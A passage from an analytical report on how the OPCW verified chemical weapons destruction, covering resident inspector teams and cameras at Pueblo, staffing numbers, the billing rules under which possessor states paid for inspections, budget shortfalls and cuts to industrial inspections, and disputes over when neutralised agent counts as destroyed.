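At larger plants, inspectors could compare readings from more places. The OPCW's model agreement suggests that, with the state's consent, inspectors could have instruments installed where workers took the munitions apart, where the plant destroyed the chemicals and metal bodies, and where the solid, liquid and gas wastes came out. A state that falsified one reading would have to adjust others to match. For example, if it reported draining more agent than it had, it would have to explain why the process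 produced too little waste.

### The working day

The Pueblo unit normally ran one shift of about ten hours a day, though operators could stay longer to finish a load. Inspectors lived in hotel-style rooms in or near the city. Each morning, their American escorts collected them, took them through the site entrance as a group and signed them in.

The inspectors worked from an office that the agreement calls the Treaty Trailer, which had the camera monitors, the recorder, a telephone and a lockable filing cabinet. They monitored the plant from there but did not control any of it. Much of their job was watching screens and checking paperwork, and they walked to the holding area or laboratory when they wanted to see something for themselves.

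The escorts accompanied inspectors everywhere on the site and passed their questions to plant staff. If the unit ran more than one shift, the outgoing inspectors briefed the next group. Inspectors carried simple tools, such as calipers, tape measures, binoculars and test papers for chemical agents. They could use the calipers, for example, to confirm that a shell's calibre matched its shipping form.

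Everyone entering the unit carried a fitted mask for emergencies. Air monitors tested for mustard almost continuously, and their alarms went off at no more than 70 per cent of the short-term exposure limit of 0.003 milligrams per cubic metre. More dangerous areas required heavier protection, up to a vapour-tight suit covering the whole body and a separate air supply.

Inspectors also had to meet medical requirements to enter areas where workers handled the munitions. They went in with escorts, and no more than two inspectors could enter a confined space together. Any equipment they took into a known toxic area might have to stay there for disposal.

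The agreement limited such entries to the minimum needed for verification and made the additional training for toxic areas optional, on the grounds that inspectors could see the destruction adequately through the cameras. So although inspectors lived nearby and came to the site each working day, much of what they knew about the most dangerous steps came from video.

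## How many inspectors did it take, and could instruments replace them?

On an average day between April 1997 and July 2023, the OPCW had about 25 inspectors at chemical weapons destruction plants worldwide. Cameras, recorders and seals helped small teams cover large sites, but the OPCW kept inspectors at the plants until destruction ended.

The average comes from a total that the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias (2024), gave after destruction was over. In *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)*, he said that the OPCW had carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction facilities, which took 236,150 inspector-days. India's national authority (NACWC) publishes the same figures in almost the same words, so its figures are not an independent count.

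Arias added that one inspector working without interruption would have needed about 647 years, which is the total number of inspector-days divided by 365. The total averages about 115 inspector-days per inspection and about 5,100 per facility, or 14 years of one person's time. There were 9,565 days between the treaty's entry into force and the destruction of the last rocket, so the average was 24.7 inspectors a day.

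### What the total counts

Arias did not define an inspection or an inspector-day, but it is fairly clear that his total of 2,053 inspections over 26 years covers only destruction plants. According to GAO, the OPCW had already carried out nearly 1,600 inspections of all kinds by the end of 2003, 376 of them at destruction plants, so 2,053 would be far too low for all kinds over the full period.

According to its annual report for 2019, the OPCW (2021) carried out 30 inspections at three American destruction plants that year, which took 3,435 inspector-days. That is 114.5 inspector-days per inspection, almost exactly the average in Arias's figures. An inspection at an industrial site took about 11.

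Since inspectors are always present at these plants, an "inspection" most likely means a tour of duty of several weeks. In the agreement for the Explosive Destruction System at Pueblo, the OPCW estimated the period of inspection at about 42 days for planning purposes. The thirty inspections at three plants in 2019 work out to one every 36 or 37 days at each plant, which is close to that estimate.

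It is harder to tell whether an inspector-day includes rest days. If the OPCW counted only working days in a five-day week, an average of about 35 people were stationed near the plants, rather than 25.

Both figures exclude the extra staff needed to cover for inspectors who are on leave, in training or at headquarters. As a hypothetical example, if each inspector spent half the year at destruction plants, the OPCW would need about 50 inspectors to keep 25 in place.

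The average also does not show large changes over time. The table gives figures from the OPCW's annual reports for 2019, 2020 (OPCW (2021)) and 2021 (OPCW (2022)), with the daily average calculated from the inspector-days. The OPCW counted three inspected destruction plants in each of these years, all in the United States.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections at destruction plants | 30 | 29 | 29 |
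| Inspector-days at destruction plants | 3,435 | 3,798 | 4,064 |
| Average number of inspectors per day | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Category 1 agent destroyed, tonnes | 612 | 592 | 434 |
| Industrial inspections | 241 | 82 | 80 |

Only nine to eleven inspectors a day were at the plants in these years, so the daily number must have been above 25 for long periods earlier.

The table also shows that inspection effort did not rise and fall with the tonnage destroyed. Between 2019 and 2021, the amount of agent destroyed fell by 29 per cent while inspector-days rose by 18 per cent. Over the whole period from 1997, the OPCW averaged about 3.3 inspector-days per tonne, but in 2021 it used 9.4. A resident team has to be on site whether the plant destroys ten tonnes that week or one, so a slow plant needs more inspector-days per tonne.

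In 2019, inspecting the three destruction plants took more inspector-days than all 241 industrial inspections, which together took 2,627. The balance was similar in 2018, when industrial inspections took 3,053 inspector-days, or 45 per cent of the total (OPCW, 2019).

### How many people does one post need?

Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 inspectors (168 ÷ 40) if each works 40 of the week's 168 hours and is never ill, on leave or in training. If each is available for 46 weeks of the year, the number rises to about 4.7.

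Inspectors who live near a plant for several weeks at a time can work longer hours during their stay and rest afterwards. The next table compares some possible work patterns, which are illustrations rather than OPCW rosters.

| Pattern for one round-the-clock post | Inspectors near the plant | Inspectors on the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week, 52 weeks a year | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 40-hour week, 46 weeks a year | 4.2 | 4.7 |
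| 8-hour shift every day, half the year at the plant | 3 | 6 |
| 12-hour shift every day, half the year at the plant | 2 | 4 |

Working twelve-hour shifts instead of a 40-hour week halves the number of inspectors needed near the plant. It barely changes the payroll, because each inspector still works roughly the same number of hours over the year. Long shifts therefore save mainly on beds, meals and transport, but tired inspectors may miss things on a screen.

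Rotating inspectors also uses up working time. If travel and briefings take three days of every tour, an inspector loses 7 per cent of a 42-day tour but 14 per cent of a 21-day one. Longer tours waste less time, but they keep inspectors away from home for longer and may make them too familiar with the staff they are checking.

### The team at Pueblo

For Pueblo's explosive unit, the OPCW planned a team of two or three inspectors. Each group on shift had to include at least two people, and the site had room for one group per shift. Two people could not watch a plant around the clock for weeks, since keeping two on duty at all times takes 8.4 people working 40-hour weeks.

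The Pueblo team could be this small because the unit normally ran for about ten hours a day, six days a week, with Saturdays for maintenance and any deliveries. Keeping two inspectors on duty for five ten-hour days takes 2.5 people on a 40-hour week, and adding Saturday raises that to three. The agreement does not explain the team's size this way, but the arithmetic fits the planned two or three inspectors.

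At Pueblo, instruments probably saved the most labour outside working hours, when inspectors could rely on the seals and the camera recorder. Covering only the 50 hours of destruction each week, instead of all 168 hours, cut the staff needed by about 70 per cent. "Continuous presence" therefore meant that inspectors stayed for the whole campaign, not that someone was watching at every moment.

Small teams are fragile, and the rotation rules made them slightly more so. If the OPCW replaced one member of a two-person team every 21 days, the shortest interval allowed, each inspector would stay for 42 days, as long as the planned inspection period.

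If an inspector had to leave urgently, for example because of illness, the OPCW could send one replacement after giving the United States at least three working days' notice. The inspector who left could not return before the next planned rotation. With a team of two, one illness could leave a single inspector on site for several days, below the minimum for a group on shift.

New arrivals also had to get a badge, a briefing and a mask from the depot before they could work. The first briefing covered safety and mask fitting and could last up to three hours. The depot did all this only during its working hours, Monday to Thursday, so an inspector who reached Pueblo on a Thursday evening might have had to wait until Monday, even though the unit was running on Friday.

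The OPCW could use one team instead of two when two plants were side by side. If Pueblo's main plant and the explosive unit were operating at the same time, inspectors from the main plant could cover both, and the team's size would depend on the work. Inspectors could also do less during planned breaks in destruction, or move to another destruction plant after giving 72 hours' notice.

### How large was the inspectorate?

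In 2002, the Secretariat had 507 authorised posts, and about 60 per cent of its staff worked on inspections, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002). That comes to roughly 300 people, including both the inspectors who travelled and the planners and other support staff. Their work covered industrial sites, storage depots and former production plants as well as destruction facilities.

The OPCW recorded 7,225 inspector-days in 2019 for all its missions, including its operations in Syria. That works out to about 20 people away on inspections on an average day, nearly half of them at the three American destruction plants.

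The OPCW struggled to predict how many inspectors it would need. In 2002, it projected that the number of operating destruction plants would rise from six to 12 by 2006. Less than two years later, GAO reported a projected rise from seven to nine by 2007. Rogelio Pfirter, then Director-General, told a UN committee in October 2002 that, by some estimates, inspection activities would grow fivefold (Acronym Institute, *OPCW Budget Problems Explored in Report to Congress*, 2002).

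Inspections at destruction plants grew much less than that on average, from about 56 a year up to the end of 2003 to 86 a year from then until July 2023. This does not prove the estimates wrong, because Pfirter was speaking of inspection activities in general and the busiest years may have been well above the average.

The Secretariat projected how many inspections it would carry out from the destruction plans of the states that owned the plants, but plants often opened late or broke down. The State Department told GAO that these plans had together overstated destruction, and therefore the monitoring it required, by 30 per cent or more. If the OPCW had hired 26 inspectors to match such plans, it would have needed only about 20.

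This uncertainty made staffing difficult. Extra inspectors would have been idle when a plant was delayed, but a shortage would have been serious once the plant opened, because the treaty did not allow the OPCW to leave a working plant unattended. The budget made staffing harder still, and the Secretariat had imposed a hiring freeze by 2002.

### Attempts to use fewer people

By 2004, the Secretariat was trying to use its inspectors more efficiently. It had already cut the usual team at storage depots from eight people in 2002 to six in 2003, which lowered travel costs and daily allowances. If visits stayed the same length, each required a quarter fewer inspector-days. The cut did not apply to the resident teams at destruction plants, which used far more inspector time overall.

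The Secretariat had devised one-year contracts for part-time inspectors at destruction plants, but GAO reported in March 2004 that they were not yet in use. GAO expected the contracts to reduce staff costs and make teams easier to assign, but did not estimate the saving. The contracts suited plants that ran in campaigns, because the OPCW could call on part-time staff when a plant was running without having to pay them a full salary during a long shutdown.

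Part-time inspectors still needed the full set of qualifications. At Pueblo, for instance, an inspector had to arrive with training in hazardous waste operations and emergency response, and with a current medical certificate. The fewer days inspectors worked, the more their training cost per day worked. Part-time contracts would therefore save the most money if the OPCW could rehire people who already knew the plants.

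The OPCW now also gains flexibility by keeping all its inspectors in a single pool. The OPCW trains them for different types of mission, according to its *Inspectorate Division*. Inspectors in the industry unit can advise on and support work at weapons facilities. A second unit handles weapons facilities and contingency missions, such as investigations of alleged use. If a destruction plant stops unexpectedly, inspectors with wider training can do other work.

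The most ambitious proposal was to use more monitoring and recording equipment at destruction plants so that fewer inspectors would have to be on site. The OPCW and member states were exploring this in 2004, and GAO reported that they were looking for alternatives that might cut costs without making inspections less credible. The treaty's requirement for physical presence limited how far equipment could replace inspectors.

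### What cameras could replace

The Pueblo agreement illustrates how far this approach had gone by 2018. The inspectors had five cameras of their own, and keeping one person around the clock at each position they covered would take 21 people working 40-hour weeks. Nobody would have staffed the plant that way, but the figure shows how much observation a camera can take over.

The number of plant-controlled cameras also seems to have grown while the team stayed small. Changes marked in the revised agreement suggest that a list of eleven cameras replaced a list of four. Some of the increase may reflect the layout, since the final list covers two enclosures with a vessel in each.

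Inspectors also saved labour by using the plant's own gauges and laboratory instead of running their own. But somebody still had to check the readings, and one person at a screen can follow only a limited number of views.

People also had to be nearby to take over if a camera failed, because sending somebody from The Hague would have taken days. Unlike a camera, an inspector can ask for an extra sample or follow up on an odd answer.

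These needs set a minimum size for any resident team. Keeping two people at a plant all year takes 730 inspector-days, so three separate plants would take 2,190. The OPCW used 3,435 in 2019. Even if better instruments had reduced every team to two, it would have used only about 36 per cent fewer inspector-days. A larger cut would have required plants to share teams or the OPCW to stop keeping inspectors in residence.

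The totals also show little sign that instruments had reduced the inspector time needed for each inspection by the end. An inspection took about 115 inspector-days on average over the whole period, compared with 115 in 2019 and 140 in 2021. This comparison is crude, because the plants differed and the OPCW may have changed the length of its tours, but it suggests that cameras mostly helped a team of a given size see more.

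Documents and video did entirely replace inspectors during the destruction of old chemical munitions that the United States sometimes found outside its main stockpile. It destroyed these munitions a few at a time. In April and May 2019, it destroyed a mortar cartridge and four German-style "Traktor" rockets, which together held about 22 kg of an unknown agent. The OPCW sent inspectors in January 2020 to review the documents and video recordings, and they confirmed the destruction.

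The OPCW used the same method for small batches in 2020 and 2021, including one of 30 fuses. Stationing people at a plant for weeks to see five munitions destroyed would make little sense. The 22 kg was less than 0.004 per cent of the agent the OPCW verified as destroyed in 2019, so a mistake would have had a limited effect. But the inspectors had to rely on footage that the inspected state supplied, and they could no longer ask for a camera to be moved or a munition to be sampled.

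The success of these reviews does not show that cameras could have replaced resident teams at the main plants. Workers there repeated the same steps for thousands of munitions, and a small diversion each day could have added up to a military quantity. In 2021, the OPCW still described its verification at those plants as a combination of continuous presence, monitoring and recording equipment, and document review.

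### The seven-year limit

The OPCW's founders limited staff to seven years of service because they wanted fewer career employees. By 2002, the Secretariat was hiring people on three-year contracts, renewable one year at a time. Member states had still not agreed on when the seven years started, and GAO reported that this was making staff costs harder to manage.

The date from which tenure was counted mattered a great deal to the first inspectors. If the OPCW had counted from 1997, inspectors hired that year would have had to leave in 2004, just as it was preparing for more destruction plants. A later date would have let them stay longer, but many might then have had to leave at once.

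A strict seven-year limit on service means replacing at least one-seventh of the staff each year on average. For the roughly 300 people who worked on inspections in 2002, that would be about 43 a year. Destruction lasted 26 years, so the OPCW would have needed nearly four generations of inspectors. If a new inspector takes a year to learn the job, at least one year in every seven is spent on training.

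Turnover also has benefits. It opens posts to people from more countries, and inspectors who expect to leave have less reason to stay on good terms with a government for the sake of their careers. But an experienced inspector may notice that a gauge reading is wrong for that stage of the process without having to look it up, as a newcomer would. Short contracts can also make good people leave before the limit. In October 2002, VERTIC, a British research centre on verification, called for urgent steps to improve the OPCW's staffing and morale, according to the Acronym Institute.

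Losing expertise became a more pressing problem when destruction ended. An inspector hired in July 2023 would reach the seven-year limit in July 2030. If the OPCW applied the limit strictly and rehired no one, nobody on its staff after that would have served there while a declared stockpile was being destroyed. Arias called it imperative to preserve this knowledge, partly because a new member state might one day declare chemical weapons. Inspectors still get some practice from work on the munitions that Japan abandoned in China, and the OPCW trains them at a technical centre that opened in 2023.

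### Keeping inspectors in place during the pandemic

The pandemic sharply reduced most of the OPCW's inspections, but not those at destruction plants. In 2020, industrial inspections fell by two-thirds, and the OPCW suspended all inspections of abandoned chemical weapons. At the American destruction plants, it carried out 29 inspections, one fewer than in 2019, and inspector-days rose by 11 per cent. The plants destroyed nearly as much agent as in 2019.

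The United States sent the OPCW a letter on measures for inspections during the pandemic, and the OPCW used its resident teams for more tasks. In 2020, inspectors at the destruction plants carried out all four inspections of nearby storage depots. These took 54 inspector-days in total, compared with 100 for three inspections in 2019. Part of the reduction probably came from not sending a separate team. In 2021, resident teams did two of the four storage inspections.

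The United States also proposed that the resident team at Blue Grass carry out the 2020 review of recovered munitions. In October 2020, the OPCW carried out a final engineering review of three new detonation chambers at Pueblo.

Inspector-days per inspection at the destruction plants rose from about 115 in 2019 to 131 in 2020 and 140 in 2021. Longer tours, larger teams or time in quarantine could each explain the rise. Continuous presence took more inspector time during the pandemic, even though the OPCW counted the same number of plants.

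Resident inspection is easier to sustain when travel is difficult. On a 42-day tour, one journey gives the OPCW 42 inspector-days. Inspectors of industrial sites make much shorter visits to many countries, so closed borders disrupt far more of their work. By 2020, all the remaining declared stockpiles were also in one country, so the OPCW had to deal with only one government's entry rules to reach them.

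Sending the teams home would also have been risky. A team that left in the spring of 2020 might have been stuck abroad when destruction resumed, if the agreements for the remaining plants allowed a restart without inspectors, as the agreement for Pueblo's explosive unit did.

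## What did it cost, who paid, and what other inspections were cut?

States that owned chemical weapons had to pay for inspecting them. But under the billing rules that member states agreed on, the OPCW recovered only about two-thirds of what it spent on those inspections, and in the early years much of the money came late. The OPCW could not withdraw its inspectors from a working destruction plant, so when it ran short of money in 2001 and 2002, it cancelled inspections of the chemical industry instead.

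### The payment rule

Under paragraph 16 of the OPCW's *Article IV*, the treaty text on destroying chemical weapons, each state must pay for the destruction of its own weapons. It must also pay for verification of their storage and destruction, "unless the Executive Council decides otherwise". Article V has a similar rule for factories that once made chemical weapons. Kelle (2007) calls this the "possessor pays" principle in *From Paper to Reality*, a conference paper on verification and its costs.

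Paragraph 16 also has an exception for states that inspect each other. If two states had a verification agreement that met the treaty's standards, the Council could limit the OPCW to additional checks. All members would then share the cost of those checks in proportion to their United Nations contributions. The 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was an obvious candidate, but the OPCW stationed its own inspectors at American and Russian plants.

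Other governments often helped pay for the destruction itself. According to GAO, by December 2003 foreign donors had firmly committed about $585 million to Russia's destruction programme, while Russia had spent about $95 million. The treaty still required Russia to pay for the inspections.

### What counts as an inspector's salary?

Travel and daily allowances were fairly easy to bill. Salaries caused a dispute that occupied the first three sessions of the Conference of the States Parties, because an inspector earns a salary all year but spends only part of the year at any one state's plants.

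The disagreement went back to the treaty negotiations. In 1988 the Soviet representative in Geneva divided the future organisation's budget into administrative expenses, which included personnel, and operational expenses for inspections on a state's territory. A state that accepted this division could argue that it owed the OPCW for an inspector's flights and hotel but not salary. According to Kelle, other members worried in late 1997 that Russia would interpret the newly agreed temporary wording this way.

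The OPCW's *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V* (1998), a decision of its conference of member states, sets the daily charge for an inspector at one year's base salary divided by 365. Some states had wanted to divide by the number of days an inspector actually works, which would have produced higher bills, but the larger possessor states refused.

The choice of divisor made a big difference to the daily charge. Suppose an inspector earns a base salary of €73,000 and works 220 days a year (both figures are invented). Dividing the salary by 365 gives a daily charge of €200, while dividing it by 220 gives €332. For 100 working days at a plant, the state would pay €20,000 under the first method and €33,200 under the second. Even if the inspector spent all 220 working days there, the first method would recover only 60 per cent of the salary. The OPCW's general budget would have to cover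 the other 40 per cent, which pays for weekends, holidays and leave.

The definition of base salary also kept the bills down. For professional staff, it covered net salary and a cost-of-living adjustment for the duty station. It left out benefits the OPCW also had to pay for, such as medical insurance and education grants, which the OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997) lists separately as common staff costs.

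The OPCW charged an average salary for every inspector, regardless of which inspectors went. For 1998, it based the average on a seven-person team of a senior team leader, five other professional inspectors and an assistant. It could revise this composition each year.

States also paid for some work at headquarters. For each inspection at a destruction plant, the OPCW could bill for eight inspector-days, with two people spending two days on planning and two people spending two days on the report. For storage depots and former production plants, it could bill for ten. These extra days were a larger share of short inspections. Eight days add about 7 per cent to a typical destruction-plant inspection of 115 inspector-days. The three depot inspections in 2019 averaged 33 inspector-days each, so ten extra days would have added about 30 per cent.

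### "Full costs" or two-thirds?

US government sources seem to disagree about how much the OPCW recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021), a briefing for Congress, says that states must reimburse the "full costs" of verification on their territory under Articles IV and V. But GAO reported in 2004 that the OPCW recovered about two-thirds of what it spent on inspections at destruction plants.

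According to a footnote in GAO's report, the OPCW recovered all its operational expenses but only about one-third of the inspectors' salary costs, which largely explains the difference. "Full costs" therefore fairly summarizes the duty in paragraph 16, but not what the OPCW received under the 1998 formula.

GAO's two fractions also imply that operational expenses and salaries were roughly equal. If operational expenses are O and salaries are S, the OPCW recovers O + S/3, which is two-thirds of the total, O + S, only if O equals S. So for every €100 that an inspection cost, the inspected state paid all of the roughly €50 for travel and other operational expenses, and about €17 of the €50 for salaries.

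GAO does not explain why the salary share was one-third, but the divisor of 365 suggests a reason. With that divisor, the OPCW would recover a third of an inspector's base salary by billing states for about 122 days of that person's time each year. The inspector would spend the rest of the year on leave, training, headquarters work and inspections that the OPCW could not bill.

All members paid the remaining third through their annual contributions, of which the United States provided about 22 per cent. The United States therefore covered about 74 per cent of the cost of an inspection at an American plant (two-thirds plus 22 per cent of one-third), and the other members covered 26 per cent.

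Kelle reports that other members thought the possessor states were close to violating the principle. He considers the sums "almost negligible" compared with the cost of destroying the weapons.

### Why the money did not arrive

Between 1997 and June 2002, the OPCW collected only about half of the reimbursements it had budgeted for. The table uses figures from GAO's October 2002 report, in millions of 2001 dollars. GAO reported collections as a running total, which is converted here into amounts for each period.

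| Period | Expected | Invoiced | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2002 (invoices to February, payments to 18 June) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 26.1 | 15.5 | 13.5 |

Unpaid invoices came to about $2.1 million, but the larger problem was that the OPCW invoiced about $10.5 million less than it had expected. Part of that shortfall arose because the 2002 invoices covered only two months. Even excluding 2002, the OPCW invoiced 36 per cent less than expected.

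Most of that gap probably came from the possessor states' destruction plans, which overstated activity by 30 per cent or more, according to the State Department's estimate. If a plant opens six months late, it needs no resident inspectors for those six months, so the OPCW has no inspection costs to bill for that period.

The OPCW had usually hired the inspectors already, however, and still had to pay them. For example, if a year of inspections at a plant should cost €100, split equally between operational expenses and salaries, the OPCW expects to recover €67 and pay €33 itself. If the plant runs for only 70 per cent of the planned time, operational expenses fall to €35 but salaries stay at €50. The OPCW then recovers about €47 of the €85 total and pays €38 itself, which is 15 per cent more than it expected to pay, even though the inspections cost less overall.

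In 2000 the Secretariat made this worse by spending money it expected to receive for inspections that never took place. According to the State Department, much of this income would never become due. The OPCW ended the year with a deficit of more than $2.8 million.

Invoicing caused further delays. The Secretariat often sent its invoices late, and some contained errors, so states withheld payment until it corrected them. States usually did not pay in the year they were invoiced, and often took several years. By the end of 1998 the OPCW had collected only about 4 per cent of what it had invoiced.

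The State Department said that neither of the two largest possessors, the United States and Russia, had the legal authority and funding to pay its inspection bills from 1999 until late 2001. This is hard to reconcile with the $8.6 million that the OPCW collected in 1999 and 2000. Other possessor states may have paid some of it, or the State Department may have meant only bills for inspections in those years, rather than all payments made during them.

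In June 2002, the United States owed $1.4 million of the roughly $2 million outstanding, so Russia owed at most about $0.6 million. GAO does not say how much Russia had paid. Russia's bills must have been mainly for storage depots and former production plants, because its first destruction plant was not due to start work until December 2002.

The OPCW's *Programme and Budget 2001* (2000) records that in May 2000 the Conference urged states to pay their overdue inspection bills immediately. The Conference also asked them to pay each invoice from 1997 to 2001 in full within 30 days of receiving it.

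The OPCW had little cash to cover the delay. In 1997 its members set up a Working Capital Fund of 10 million guilders for such shortages. The first budget was 88.9 million guilders for eight months, so the fund could cover less than one month's planned spending. The OPCW also had to repay any borrowing by the end of the year, so the fund was least useful in the last months, when cash was shortest.

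### Fewer inspections of the chemical industry

The shortfall most affected inspections of commercial chemical plants, where inspectors check that factories are not making chemical weapons or supplying ingredients for them. The OPCW planned 132 of these inspections a year. According to GAO, it carried out 75 in 2001 and 85 in 2002, which was 104 fewer than planned over the two years.

In 2001 the OPCW carried out 200 of its 293 planned inspections, completing 57 per cent of the industrial ones and 78 per cent of the rest. Some of the planned military inspections probably didn't take place because destruction plants were idle when the OPCW had expected them to be running.

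The treaty gave the OPCW little choice about which inspections to cut, since it required a continuous presence at working destruction plants but set no annual number of industrial inspections. The billing rules also favored cutting industrial inspections. These were not reimbursed, so the OPCW kept everything it saved by cancelling one. Cancelling an inspection at a destruction plant would save the operational expenses but lose the reimbursement for them and the contribution to salaries.

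Cancelling the same €100 inspection would save the OPCW €50 in operational expenses but lose it €67 in income, leaving it €17 worse off. Late payment weakened this effect in the short run, because the OPCW spent cash on an inspection immediately even if the state paid for it three years later. But over several years, reducing the resident teams would have done little to balance the budget unless the OPCW also employed fewer inspectors.

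The OPCW saved fairly little inspector time by cancelling the 104 inspections, which were a large part of its industrial programme. At the 2019 average of about 11 inspector-days each, they would have taken roughly 1,100 inspector-days over two years, about as many as ten typical inspections at destruction plants.

It is harder to judge how much this weakened the treaty. If the OPCW had to postpone some inspections, industrial ones were usually the safer choice, because inspectors can still find evidence at a factory a year late. But a factory owner who expects no visit for years has less reason to fear being caught, and could return equipment used for a banned batch to ordinary production before inspectors arrive.

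By the end of 2003, inspectors had visited only 514 of the 5,460 commercial facilities that states had declared. Visiting each of them once would have taken about 73 years at the 2001 rate, compared with 41 years at the planned rate.

The largest gap was at plants making "discrete organic chemicals", a broad group of ordinary commercial compounds. Inspectors had visited 163 of these 4,492 plants, or fewer than 4 per cent. US and OPCW officials told GAO that some could be used to hide banned work or be adapted to produce chemicals for weapons. The OPCW estimated that fewer than 20 per cent posed a highly relevant risk, but that could still mean almost 900 plants.

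According to GAO, the OPCW also cut its spending on international cooperation and assistance from $3 million to $2 million in 2001. It planned to leave 33 posts vacant in 2003, including 22 for inspection and verification.

### How the OPCW repaired its budget

For 2003, the OPCW began estimating its income from 30 per cent fewer inspection days than the destruction plans implied, but it kept enough inspectors to cope if plants ran more than expected. It then reduced the resulting estimate of reimbursements by a sixth, because it would bill for work in November and December the following year. The budget therefore included about €58 for every €100 of reimbursements that the plans implied.

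The Secretariat also moved its invoicing online and began using actual payroll costs to forecast salaries. The Conference made it easier to draw on the Working Capital Fund late in the year. Several governments gave extra money, including $2 million from the United States. In 2003 the OPCW carried out all 132 of its planned industrial inspections.

Cash was still a concern in 2019. In its report for that year, the OPCW described its cash situation as "tenuous" and said it gave member states monthly updates that included unpaid inspection bills. It still completed 241 industrial inspections that year.

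American payments for inspections still varied widely from year to year. The Congressional Research Service gives the following costs under Articles IV and V, apparently in thousands of euros:

| US fiscal year | Articles IV and V costs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,500 | Actual |
| 2019 | 352 | Actual |
| 2020 | 972 | Actual |
| 2021 | 2,000 | Estimate |
| 2022 | 2,000 | Request |

The inspectors' workload alone cannot explain the tenfold drop between 2018 and 2019. American destruction plants used 3,435 inspector-days in 2019, and €352,000 would pay only about €100 for each. The amounts more likely depend on when bills arrived and which fiscal year the United States charged them to, so an average over several years is a better guide to what inspections cost.

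### What did an inspector-day cost?

An inspector-day at a destruction plant cost the OPCW very roughly €700 in salary and operational expenses. Including a full share of the verification budget raises the figure to perhaps €4,000 to €5,000. Both figures are estimates from budgets and bills.

The lower figure is based on the American costs in the table, which average about €1.76 million a year. The plants used an average of 3,766 inspector-days a year from 2019 to 2021, so the United States paid roughly €470 per inspector-day. If that covered two-thirds of the cost, the full cost was about €700 per inspector-day.

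The early invoices give a similar result. Through the end of 2001, the OPCW invoiced about $3.2 million a year. In its early years it carried out about 56 inspections a year at destruction plants, each taking 115 inspector-days. That works out to about $500 per inspector-day, which is slightly too high for destruction plants alone because the invoices also covered depots and former production plants.

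The higher figure includes the staff and equipment that support the inspectors, such as planners, trainers and the people who check declarations. The OPCW's regular budget for 2021 was €71.7 million, and the organisation used 7,225 inspector-days in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. If verification took 40 to 50 per cent of the budget, each inspector-day cost between €4,000 and €5,000.

That range for verification's share comes from the OPCW's budgets for 2005 and 2026. In the 2005 budget, verification received €38.1 million of €75.7 million, or 50 per cent. In the 2026 budget, it received €33.2 million of €82.9 million, or 40 per cent (OPCW, 2025).

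Verification's share had been higher at the start, but sources differ on the figure. According to an article published by the Indian research institute IDSA (2017), more than 85 per cent of the OPCW's resources went to verification and declarations when the treaty took effect. The OPCW's first budget allocated 67 per cent to the chapter for verification costs. The higher figure may include some administrative work that supported inspections.

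The higher estimate overstates what the OPCW would save by removing one inspector from a plant, because much of the verification budget supports an inspectorate that the OPCW needs for other work. In the 2026 budget, three years after the last declared stockpile was destroyed, verification still received only 13 per cent less than in 2005, before allowing for inflation. The cost of adding or removing a resident inspector is closer to the lower estimate plus the part of the salary and benefits that the billing formula left out.

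### Compared with the cost of destruction

Verification cost far less than destruction. The 236,150 inspector-days at destruction plants worldwide would have cost about €165 million at €700 each, or about €1.2 billion at €5,000 each.

By the end of fiscal year 2003, the American destruction programme had spent $11.4 billion, and GAO estimated its lifetime cost at $24 billion. Inspections worldwide cost between 0.7 and 5 per cent of that estimate, if a euro is treated as roughly equal to a dollar. The true share was almost certainly lower, because this calculation compares the cost of inspections in every possessor state with the cost of destruction in only one. The $24 billion estimate also dates from when the United States expected its last plant to finish in 2014. Destruction continued until 2023, so the programme probably cost more.

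These estimates leave out what the inspected state spent on hosting inspectors. At Pueblo, the United States provided escorts, an office, cameras and laboratory work. The plant would have needed some of this anyway, such as the laboratory, but the escorts were there because of the inspectors. A plant could also lose working time while inspectors installed equipment or resolved a discrepancy, and the operator would still have to pay the staff.

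In June 2002 the United States owed the OPCW $1.4 million, which was nearly 3 per cent of the OPCW's annual budget but only about 0.01 per cent of what the American destruction programme had spent by the following year. The United States could clearly afford the bill, but State Department officials told GAO that both the United States and Russia had struggled to find a source of funds and get the money appropriated. By 2021, the United States paid for inspections from the State Department's account for contributions to international organisations, which was separate from the budget for destroying the weapons.

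## What did governments and the OPCW disagree about?

Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, five and eleven years after the latest date the treaty allowed. The most serious dispute about destruction was how to respond to these delays. Governments also had to settle when a weapon counted as destroyed, who should verify this and how much inspectors could see. These decisions affected how long the resident teams stayed and what they could report.

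### When was a weapon destroyed?

The dispute was over whether chemical agent counted as destroyed once it had been neutralised, or only after the resulting liquid had also been treated. Burning destroys agent in one step, but neutralisation usually takes two because this liquid, called hydrolysate (often "reaction mass" in Russian accounts), still needs treatment.

The treaty's definition of destruction can support either view. It requires an "essentially irreversible" conversion into a form unsuitable for producing chemical weapons. A state that wanted to count neutralised agent as destroyed early could argue that it is useless as a weapon and turning it back into agent would make little sense.

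On the other hand, the definition refers to producing weapons as well as using them. Neutralising mustard with water creates thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard. The treaty lists it in Schedule 2, which includes ingredients for chemical weapons. A state that stopped after the first stage could be left with tanks of a listed chemical. Counting the mustard as destroyed at that point would also give the state less reason to build the second stage.

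Russia used a two-stage process. An undated article on the news site DefenceTalk describes workers rinsing the emptied casings, burning them clean and crushing them, while the neutralised mass went to high-temperature furnaces.

The choice mattered for Russia's deadlines. Russia had to destroy 8,000 tonnes, 20 per cent of its 40,000-tonne stockpile, by 29 April 2007. Viktor Kholstov, a senior official in the Russian programme, expected to reach about 8,553 tonnes, according to DefenceTalk. But under the plans GAO described in 2004, the plants at Gorny and Kambarka were to destroy only 7,480 tonnes of blister agent between them. Russia would have been 520 tonnes short even if both had finished by the deadline, and Kambarka was not due to finish until December 2009.

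Russia therefore needed to destroy some nerve agent too. Its first nerve agent plant, at Maradykovsky, opened only in September 2006, according to a paper published by the Italian research institute IAI. If the nerve agent counted only after the second stage, Russia would have had much less time to reach its target.

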